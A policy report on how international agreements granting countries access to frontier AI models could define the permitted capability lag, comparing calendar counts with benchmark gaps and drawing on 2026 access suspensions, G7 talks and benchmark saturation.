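# How to define the capability lag in agreements on access to frontier AI

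## What a lag clause promises

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Only a few companies build such models, most of them in the United States and China, and most countries have no such company. Some proposed international agreements would guarantee these countries access to another state's models if they agree not to develop frontier models of their own. The model they could use would lag behind the best one, because the state giving access wants to keep a lead and to learn what a new model can do before others have it. In this report, the supplier is the state that promises access, together with its developers, and the recipient is the state that receives it. The lag clause is the term of their agreement that sets how far behind the model will be.

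That term is hard to write because "one year behind" and "one generation behind" both look precise but can describe very different models.

### The bargain

The idea comes from work on benefit sharing, the effort to spread the gains from AI beyond the countries that build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis of the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes three things a leading state could share: the inputs to AI development (computing power, data, expertise), access to finished systems, and money. A lag clause falls under the second. Two of the paper's strategic reasons for sharing fit the bargain well. A leading state can draw other countries into common safety rules by making access conditional on them, and a country that expects to share in the results has less to fear from "losing" a race. The full bargain also requires the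 recipient to give up a programme it might otherwise have run, so what it gets in return has to be worth that.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) puts the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities alongside the redistribution of economic gains and the transfer of technology. These aims conflict in a lag clause, because sharing is a reason to supply a model close to the frontier, while non-proliferation is a reason to keep it further behind.

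Clare and colleagues also list reasons why benefit sharing might fail. One is that the market may spread AI without any agreement, since developers want customers abroad and users in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models. A guarantee is worth something only if the supplied model is better than what the recipient could have had anyway. A recipient should therefore not accept a lag longer than the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Estimates usually put that gap at some months, a figure that *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls "widely cited but proof-challenged".

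They also worry about dependence, which a frontier state can use to influence the recipient. Monitored access, which suits a cautious supplier, makes this worse. The model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) stay on the supplier's computers, and the recipient sends its requests over a network. The supplier can log those requests, filter the answers, slow the service down or end it. Handing over the weights would remove most of these controls, but also most of the protection against misuse.

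### The suspension of June 2026

The United States ended such a service in June 2026, with no agreement in place to prevent it. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work under the company's Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably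 check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working out with the government how to extend access to Glasswing's other partners, domestic and foreign.

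Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so for nineteen days its customers faced a lag equal to the gap between Fable 5 and whichever older model they fell back on. Nobody had negotiated the size or duration of that lag. As far as its terms are public, the settlement contains only commitments by Anthropic to the US government and promises foreign users nothing if they lose access again. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which says Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and inform it of malicious activity.

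Access kept shifting for the rest of the year. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. This calendar lag resulted from bargaining with a company rather than from a treaty. Britain had a similar experience with its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. In late September, Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reported that Washington wanted its own review to come first. The administration had dropped the request by 12 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s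 testing of AI models* (2026).

### The G7 talks and the agreements in force

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the suspension was in force. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected users outside the United States access to advanced American models. A diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. The difference matters because a company cannot promise that its government will forgo frontier development.

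The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes no access scheme among the commitments in the leaders' joint statement. The leaders tasked officials and experts with assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. In Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, French President Emmanuel Macron expected that progress within weeks. He argued that nobody would buy American AI for fear that it could be shut off at any moment.

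A search of public reports up to 2 December found no sign that the G7 had adopted the access scheme. When G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, they discussed sharing information about cyberattacks and agreed to consider common methods of risk assessment, as Jiji Press reported in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. Separately from the access scheme, France had wanted a G7 group to test advanced models and share reports of incidents. The United States would not join the other six in a statement on the group, and France intends to try again in December, according to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays Politico Europe.

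By then at least one would-be recipient was looking for alternatives. In June Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the summit that Europe's use of the best models was in both sides' interest. On 2 December she said, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*, that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies and that Europe should invest where dependence is riskiest.

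The same search found no agreement in force that states a numerical lag. An unpublished one may exist. The published deals nearest to the subject cover other things:

- The United Arab Emirates has licence-free access to "advanced computing items" from the United States under terms that Combs (2026), in *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership*, describes. This shares the means of development, which the access bargain would have a recipient do without.
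- The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November, sets up a common framework for securing AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).
- In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November, governments reaffirm their interest in AI that is "widely available to all", a phrase with no date or distance in it.

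### What the drafter has to decide

With no precedent to copy, whoever writes a lag clause has to settle five things:

- Which model counts as the frontier. This is the reference model, and it could be the supplier's best public release, the best release by anyone, or the best model in the supplier's laboratories, released or not.
- The unit. It could be months, points on a benchmark, points on a capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (one score per model, estimated from many benchmarks), multiples of training compute, or effective compute, which also counts the gains from better algorithms.
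- The size of the lag in that unit.
- Who measures it, and with what access to the two models.
- Whether the number is a maximum or a minimum.

An agreement needs to describe the supplied model as exactly as it describes the reference model. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so a recipient with Fable 5 has no lag by release date or training compute. But when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, so on many cybersecurity tasks the recipient is in effect using the older model. A clause that identified the supplied model only by its product name would not account for this.

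The choice of who measures the lag is important. Under a US executive order of 2 June, the government gets a voluntary early look at models above a classified threshold. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators published powers to evaluate models. A recipient could never check a lag clause that worked by classified criteria. Published rules can also leave gaps, as in the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define it.

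### Maximum and minimum lag

A lag clause limits F − S, where F is the reference model's score and S is the supplied model's, on whatever scale the clause uses. The limit can be a maximum or a minimum, and the two create opposite reasons to cheat. A maximum lag of L requires F − S ≤ L, which protects the recipient from being further behind than L. A minimum lag requires F − S ≥ L, which protects the supplier, for whom the gap is a safety margin or a strategic lead.

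Under a maximum lag, the supplier has to pass the test and would often rather pass it with a weaker model. It therefore gains from anything that shrinks the measured difference between the supplied model and the frontier. It could tune the supplied model to the test or, if the clause counts only public releases, hold back the best model so that the frontier looks lower. Washington has already shown that it can get a release held back. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Nothing suggests that the aim was to mislead anyone abroad, but under such a clause the reference model would have stayed the same throughout the delay.

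Under a minimum lag, the recipient gains from a false pass, because it wants the best model the clause will allow. It can make the measured difference look larger by exaggerating the frontier's capabilities or, if it runs the tests itself, by giving the supplied model poor tools and settings so that the model scores badly.

This treats the supplier as one party, but it is two, the developer and its government. When the government is holding a model back, a developer that wants foreign customers shares the recipient's interest in making that model look modest. Anthropic responded to the June directive by arguing that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find as much. That may well be right, but Anthropic had revenue at stake, and a lag clause should not have to depend on its word.

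### Lag, gap and catch-up time

People use "behind" for several quantities that can easily diverge. If the frontier scored 100 points on some scale two years ago, 110 one year ago and 130 today, a recipient with the 110-point model is one year behind in time and 20 points behind in score.

The capability gap is the difference on the scale, 20 points. The calendar lag is the time since the frontier was at the supplied model's current level, twelve months. The catch-up time is how long the party behind would need to reach today's frontier, and it depends on how fast that party can improve, which the other two numbers don't measure. A recipient that can gain 5 points a year on its own would need four years, while one that can copy published methods and gain 40 points a year would need six months.

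A recipient that fears the deal will break should look at catch-up time first. A state that has same-day access to the best model over a network but no laboratories of its own has a capability gap of zero, yet its catch-up time could be many years. That time grows if the state forgoes development, and no lag clause of any size reduces it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If the 130-point model took 10²⁷ FLOP and the 110-point model took 10²⁶, the supplied model is a factor of ten behind in training compute. That factor does not directly measure what either model can do.

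An agreement may set both a minimum and a maximum lag, so that the supplied model must fall within a band. A supplier may have no model in that band. If the minimum is 5 points and the maximum is 15, a supplier whose models score 100, 110 and 130 has nothing it may supply under the agreement unless it makes a weakened version of its best model.

### Three tests for a definition

The first test of any unit of lag is how easily the supplier or the recipient can game it by changing the measured lag without changing the real one.

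Benchmark saturation can hide a lag even when the parties are honest. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so near its maximum that it no longer separates them. If the scale in the example stopped at 112, the 110-point model would seem to trail the frontier by 2 points instead of 20, and a supplier bound to a maximum lag of 5 points would appear to comply.

The same time lag produces a larger or smaller capability gap depending on the pace of progress. Progress in the example sped up, so a twelve-month lag that put the recipient 10 points behind the frontier a year ago puts it 20 points behind today. If the frontier now stays at 130 for a year, a twelve-month clause will give the recipient the frontier model itself by the end of that year, while a minimum gap of 20 points will keep the recipient at 110 until the frontier moves again.

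## Counting months since release

The simplest lag clause counts months. A first draft might read: "The supplier shall give the recipient access to the best model generally released at least six months ago." On 2 December 2026 that would have meant the best model on general release by 2 June. Most of the words in it need more work:

- "Best" calls for a ranking, and a ranking calls for a test of capability, which a calendar clause is supposed to do without. Writing "every model" instead solves this. The recipient then gets the supplier's whole range once it is six months old and chooses for itself.
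- "Model" could mean a product name, one dated version of that product, or the underlying weights without the developer's safeguards.
- "Generally released" does not settle who has to release the model or who has to be able to use it. A supplier can only promise models from its own developers, so the clause should cover only those. It also has to settle whether a release confined to the supplier's own country counts as general.
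- "At least six months ago" puts no upper limit on the model's age, because the recipient's model goes on ageing until the next one falls due. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026 and about 170 days in 2023. With releases 49 days apart, the recipient's newest model would be between six and about seven and a half months old. With 170 days between them, it could be almost a year old.

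"Shall give access" creates a duty to supply, so this draft sets a maximum lag, and the supplier may still offer a newer model. Setting a minimum lag requires a prohibition, such as "The supplier shall not give access to any model first released less than six months ago."

### When the clock starts

The six months could start at the end of training, first use inside the company, limited release to chosen organisations, or general release. An earlier start is better for the recipient.

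The end of training is the hardest to check. Developers keep training a model after the main run, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests, so they have some freedom to say when training ended, and nobody outside the company knows the date. First internal use is also hard to check, although the US government may be creating a record of it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that under a new White House framework, a model would be kept in a high-security environment during a 30-day government review, with limited access for the developer's own employees and detailed logs of who used it. These logs could help date first internal use if the supplier let the recipient see them.

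Starting the clock at the end of training would also require the supplier to provide models that the developer has decided not to release. In September Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Under this rule, the supplier would have had to provide that model six months after training ended, whatever the tests had found. A clause could exempt shelved models, but a developer can keep using a shelved model internally, and the recipient would then have no claim to it, however far ahead it was.

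Limited release is easier to see, at least when the developer announces it. From April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. R&D World reports that roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, received the model and found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities with it. Access to Mythos Preview fell due in October if the agreement counts from limited release, but never falls due if it counts only from general release.

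General release is the most public event, but it may not happen on a single day. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra, then released it in stages from 3 September, beginning with a limited set of organisations. The clause therefore has to name a stage, such as the first day any member of the public in the supplier's country can pay to use the model.

| Model | First outside access | General release | Due six months after first outside access | Due six months after general release |
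|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None under that name | October 2026 | Never |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 December 2026 | 9 December 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | In stages after 3 September | 3 March 2027 | March 2027 or later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None (shelved) | None (shelved) | Never | Never |

General release looks like the best point to start counting, but some models stay in limited release. The count could therefore start at general release or 90 days after the first outside organisation gets access, whichever comes first. Mythos Preview would then have been due for handover around January 2027. A supplier that considers such a model too dangerous to hand over would want the right to add safeguards first.

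### Whether a suspension stops the clock

The June suspension took Fable 5 off the market for nineteen days, until 1 July. Fable 5 falls due on 9 December if the clock keeps running during the suspension, on 28 December if it pauses for those nineteen days, and on 1 January 2027 if it restarts when access returns.

Whether days under suspension should count toward the six months depends on what the lag is for. If the supplier wants time to learn how the public uses and misuses a model, days on which nobody could use it should not count. Nor should they count if the purpose is a commercial head start, since the developer sold nothing on those days. But if suspensions stop the clock, the supplier's government can lengthen the lag whenever it likes by ordering one, and it can act fast. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), a briefing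 by the law firm HSF Kramer. A cap would limit this problem, for example by letting a suspension stop the clock for at most 30 days in total.

Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, but a developer able to do so would have kept its American customers. The model would have been on general release at home while unavailable abroad, and a recipient would want those days to count.

### Delays, stages and new names

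Under a maximum lag, a supplier can make the recipient wait longer by releasing the model later. Delaying release entirely is expensive because the developer earns nothing from the model in the meantime. A staged release costs less, because the developer can work with selected partners and use the model itself before the recipient's six months begin. Suppliers can also stage releases in good faith. R&D World describes OpenAI restricting GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners and limiting access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, over biosecurity concerns. The backstop should not depend on motive, because a supplier with honest safety reasons would act the same way as one that wants to keep its lead.

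Under a minimum lag, a developer that wants foreign customers has an incentive to start the count early. It could put a model on general sale for a few days at a very high price, withdraw it, and count six months from the first day. A clause can prevent this by requiring the model to stay continuously available for a minimum period.

The clause has to treat the weights and their safeguards together as the thing released. HSF Kramer describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with guardrails. If that is right, the 9 June release made generally available, under a new name, a model that selected organisations had had since April. A clause that goes by product name would count the months separately for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A clause that goes by weights alone would start the count for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, so the recipient could claim Mythos 5 in December. The supplier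 is unlikely to accept that, because it put the safeguards on Fable 5 to keep the public from getting Mythos 5.

A supplier bound to a maximum lag could also release a slightly changed version every few months and retire the previous one, so that the model due to the recipient after six months no longer runs anywhere. The agreement should require the supplier to keep each version running for the recipient. Under a minimum lag, a developer could instead release a new model as an update to an old product and claim the old product's date. A public register with a date for every version, including updates that keep the same name, would prevent most of this.

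### Smaller models and weaker settings

A promise of "a model no more than six months old" is much weaker than the promise in the first draft. Developers usually sell models in several sizes, or tiers, and a small model released last month may do only what the frontier could do a year ago. Such a model would be one month old but have a calendar lag of a year. The supplier could meet the clause indefinitely by providing new small models.

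*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, distinguishes three ways in which a test can fall short of the frontier. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the model that was at the frontier when the test took place. Tier lag arises when a stronger model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. Configuration covers whether the model could reason at length before answering, which tools it had, and how the researchers worded the prompts. A recipient can face all three at once, but a count of months measures only temporal lag.

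Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare the best model in each paper with the best publicly available model at the time. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, while major generations of the same model family and tier were about 12 points apart on average. Most papers do not state when the researchers ran their tests, so the audit assumes they did so 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that do give a date, the median gap is 3.52 points. Both figures show a gap, but its size depends heavily on the test date. The findings also reflect which models researchers chose, for reasons the audit does not establish, so they do not show how far behind a recipient state would be.

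The audit's reason for not relying on release dates also applies to a lag clause. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet came out on the same day but have clearly different ECI scores, and a measure of recency does not capture that difference. The audit found a tier lag in 4,014 papers, with a median of 12.63 points, roughly the difference between major generations. In 2,588 of those papers, the researchers had used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4, a stronger model from March 2023, was available. A supplier bound by a limit on age could have replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and looked more generous because the weaker model was newer.

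That pair also shows that a single day can change the result. The two dates in the audit are exactly 90 days apart, which is inside the window for tier lag. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, which puts the pair outside the window. When Gringras and Salahshoor used OpenAI's date, the median tier lag fell from 12.63 to 8.54 points. Any clause with a cut-off will have cases like this, so the parties should agree on each model's release date when the model comes out, rather than when access to it falls due.

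A model's configuration may matter as much as its tier. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems for models to fix. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, including less reasoning, fewer tools and simpler supporting software, which lower the score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model, so the example shows how losses can compound but doesn't measure the effect of any one setting. Still, a supplier could turn off reasoning or withhold tools without changing the model's name or release date. The clause should require the settings, tools and usage limits that the supplier's own paying customers get.

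"Every model", with full settings, closes most of these gaps, because the recipient gets the large model along with the small ones.

### What the calendar does well

Counting months requires no test, so the parties do not have to agree on a benchmark, who runs it or what tools the model may use, and no one has to keep the questions secret. Anyone can check the result, including a ministry with no AI specialists. If the lag is set at six months, the ministry can use the release announcement to work out in advance when that period ends, which helps if it has to plan a budget or train staff.

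A count of months also cannot saturate as a benchmark can, because a six-month gap is counted as six months however capable the models become. Gringras and Salahshoor prefer the ECI but still use recency as a check. They draw a main conclusion from an ECI gap only if the calendar gap is in the same direction.

Most of these advantages disappear if the count starts from an event that only the developer can see. Even with a public start date, the size of the capability gap can vary.

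### What the months cost the supplier

In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball argues that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release. After that, competitors catch up and margins shrink. This bears on the price of a lag clause, because every week of delay cuts into the period in which the developer can earn its money back.

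Ball was writing about US government limits on access, not about treaties, and the quoted passage contains no figures. But the release intervals that R&D World cites fit his account. If a leading developer releases a new frontier model about every seven weeks, each one stays at the frontier only briefly.

If Ball is right, a maximum lag of six months costs the developer little, because it has already sold the model through its most profitable months by the time it must provide it. A minimum lag of six months costs more, because it keeps the developer out of the recipient's market during those months. Ball adds that the companies building data centres assume a more or less global market for American AI services. A government that wants a long minimum lag for security reasons should therefore expect its own developers to object.

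Separating the guarantee from ordinary trade could ease this conflict. The developer could sell its newest models in the recipient's country at market prices if its government allows it, while the lag clause guarantees access on agreed terms to all models at least six months old. The recipient would then have a minimum level of access that does not depend on the market. This works only with a maximum lag, since a minimum lag would prohibit the early sales.

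### The 30-day term in the US order

The United States already has a calendar term for access to frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House's executive order of 2 June, provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the federal government access to certain models for "up to 30 days" before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government's head start puts everyone else up to 30 days behind it.

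Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes an earlier, leaked draft that set access at up to 90 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reports that the period was cut from 90 days to 30, and says the 30 days run before "any wider release". The signed order specifies that they run before release to trusted partners, which may come well before general release.

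If the draft's "wider release" meant general release, the cut from 90 days to 30 was smaller than it looks. Mythos had a limited release in April and, if Fable 5 counts as its general release, a general release on 9 June. Ninety days before 9 June is 11 March, and 30 days before the limited release also falls in March. The government would have had the model at roughly the same time under either version.

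The order also shows that specifying a number of days settles little by itself. "Up to" 30 days sets no minimum, so one day of access would satisfy the order, which expressly creates no mandatory licensing. The order applies only to a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models the 30 days apply to.

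The details are in the framework, which the government finalised in August without publishing, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Axios had reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. A recipient negotiating with the United States would need an answer before signing, because a clause that counts months from limited release, or promises access at that stage, might conflict with rules the recipient has never seen.

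A six-month clause that starts at general release avoids most of that conflict, because the government's review is over before the six months begin, but the recipient waits longer. Selected companies had Mythos in April. If the 30-day term had applied to it, the US government could have had the model in March, about nine months before a recipient with a six-month clause would get Fable 5 in December.

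## Gaps in benchmark scores

Unlike a count of months, a benchmark measures how much less the recipient's model can do than the reference model. Both models attempt the same tasks, and each is scored on how many it completes. A clause that uses a benchmark might read: "The supplier shall give the recipient access to a model that scores no more than 20 percentage points below the reference model on benchmark B."

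That sets a maximum lag. To set a minimum lag, the clause would forbid the supplier from providing any model that scores less than 20 points below the reference model. Both versions give sensible results while the reference model scores near the middle of the scale, but the best models may pass through that range in less than a year.

### Twenty points on FrontierMath Tier 4

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model that month, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% and most leading models scored zero. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026,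 up from a previous record of 19%. The figure for May is 48%, for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents rather than a single model. This figure is less certain than the others because it comes from a wiki, AgentWiki's *FrontierMath*.

Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. The Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) said on 12 September that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved and that Epoch AI had declared Tier 4 saturated.

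If the reference model is whichever system scores best, a 20-point clause would have set these limits:

| Date | Best score | Maximum gap: supplied model must score | Minimum gap: supplied model must score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 6.3% | 0% or more | Below 0% (impossible) |
| January 2026 | 31% | 11% or more | 11% or less |
| May 2026 | 48% | 28% or more | 28% or less |
| June 2026 (corrected problems) | 88% | 68% or more | 68% or less |
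| September 2026 (corrected problems) | 97.6% | 77.6% or more | 77.6% or less |
| Once a model scores 100% | 100% | 80% or more | 80% or less |

If the frontier model's score is lower than the gap set in the agreement, any model meets a maximum gap, and no model can meet a minimum gap because it would have to score below zero. In July 2025, a supplier could have met the maximum gap with a model that solved none of the problems.

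Near the top of the scale, the limit cannot rise above 80%, however good the frontier becomes. Fable 5, at about 88%, satisfies the maximum gap today and would still satisfy it in 2030, so the supplier never has to provide anything newer. Under a minimum gap, the recipient can have Claude Opus 5 (73.2%) but not Fable 5, and it can never have a model that solves more than 80% of Tier 4. Before long, that will probably rule out every new frontier model.

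Even in the middle of the scale, the result can depend on a single problem. Tier 4 now has 41 private problems, so each is worth about 2.4 points. In September a supplied model needed 32 correct answers to stay within the maximum gap, and GPT-5.5's score of about 75% corresponds to 31. When GPT-5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* called the difference not statistically significant. A treaty that lets one problem decide between compliance and breach will produce many disputes.

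The test itself also changed during this period. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

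If no model could get credit for any of those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the old Tier 4 was 62%, and the system that scored 48% was much closer to the maximum than it seemed. The jump from 48% in May to 88% in June therefore reflects both better AI and a better test. If a clause based on these scores had been in force, the recipient's entitlement could have changed on 12 June without any change in either model.

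### Why the gap closes on any bounded test

Tier 4 saturated unusually fast, but any test with a maximum score eventually saturates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two developers whose compute grows at different rates. Compute here means effective training compute, which includes gains from better hardware and algorithms as well as greater spending.

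Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with compute C. The proof assumes that P changes smoothly and never falls as compute rises. Both developers start with compute C₀. The slower one's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the faster one's by a factor of b, where b > a > 1. After t years, the gap between their scores is P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀). If P has an upper bound, then for every such a, b and C₀:

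lim (t → ∞) [P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)] = 0

A score that never falls and has an upper bound must approach some limit as compute grows. Both developers' compute grows without end, so their scores approach the same limit, though the slower developer takes longer to get close to it. Fogelson and colleagues call such a measure "meek", because developers with small budgets catch up on it.

The same reasoning applies to a supplier that always provides the model it had a year ago. The frontier's current score and its score a year earlier approach the same limit, so the gap between them shrinks toward zero even though the calendar lag stays at twelve months. If the supplied model never improves, a gap remains, but it cannot exceed the difference between that model's score and the maximum.

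The theorem gives no dates, and the gap usually widens before it closes. An earlier paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), modelled scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gap between a fixed-budget model and the frontier started small, grew large, then almost disappeared. The frontier kept its advantage for longer on tasks that required several correct answers in a row. A 20-point maximum gap therefore constrains the supplier most in the middle of a benchmark's life and not at all at either end.

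The slower developer also has to keep improving. Frontier companies may keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else down. Fogelson and colleagues accept this but argue that the gap still closes in the long run unless shared progress stops entirely.

### Error rates on a log scale

A test can be scored by error rate as well as by accuracy. Suppose the reference model gets 99% of answers right and the supplied model gets 90%. The gap is 9 points, and the supplied model makes ten times as many mistakes. If they later reach 99.9% and 99%, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, but the supplied model still makes ten times as many mistakes. On a log scale, the gap stays the same. If ε is the error rate, log₁₀(1/ε) is 1 at 90% accuracy, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%, so the gap is 1 in both cases.

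Fogelson and colleagues derive how this scale depends on compute. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss, L, measures how badly it predicts the next token, and falls with compute as L = AC^(−α), where A and α are constants. If an answer takes T tokens and every one must be right, accuracy is roughly e^(−LT). When errors are rare, ε is therefore about LT, which gives:

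log(1/ε) ≈ α log C − log(AT)

Substituting the two developers' compute and subtracting gives a gap in log error rate of α t log(b/a). This gap grows every year without limit, even as the gap in accuracy on the same answers closes. With a commonly used estimate of α, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

A drafter could require that the supplied model make no more than five times as many errors as the reference model. On Tier 4 in September, the reported scores correspond to one wrong answer for Astra, five for Fable 5 and eleven for Opus 5, so Fable 5 would just pass and Opus 5 would fail. But if another model then solved all 41 problems and became the reference model, any supplied model that made a single mistake would fail. Measuring rare errors takes hundreds or thousands of tasks and an answer key with far fewer mistakes than the models make. Before June,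 FrontierMath's answer key had far too many mistakes for this purpose.

The scale should depend on what the recipient wants the model for. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so she gains little from further improvement once accuracy is close to 100%. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible task without help, so every further cut in the error rate is useful to him. A ministry that checks every output is like the first engineer, and a supplied model near the top of a saturated test may be almost as good for its purposes as a frontier model.

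Both scales may be wrong for a supplier worried about misuse. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms, such as guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon, depend mainly on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Once the supplied model is past that threshold, it is dangerous whether the frontier is 5 points ahead or 50. The supplier should cap the supplied model's own score on a test of that capability instead of setting a minimum gap.

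### One model, two scores

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, which is the software, tools and settings a tester uses to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can affect scores. In this benchmark, models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, must work out the goal themselves, and score higher if they use fewer actions.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The two best scores come from different reasoning effort settings, but the difference is almost as large when both harnesses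 use the maximum setting (62.7% against 98.6%).

If an agreement required a minimum gap of 20 points, a developer could supply Astra itself and, by testing it on the worse harness, present it as a model 36 points behind Astra. If the agreement set a maximum gap, a supplier could test an older model on the better harness and the reference model on the worse one, which would hide most of the real gap.

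People make this mistake without meaning to cheat. After Astra's launch, many compared its 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW's coverage had made the same comparison. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap was 55 points instead of 92.

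OpenAI had already objected to Sol's low score. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its customers do use the model with those features. ARC Prize also has a sound reason for keeping the Standard harness, since only a common interface allows a like-for-like comparison between developers.

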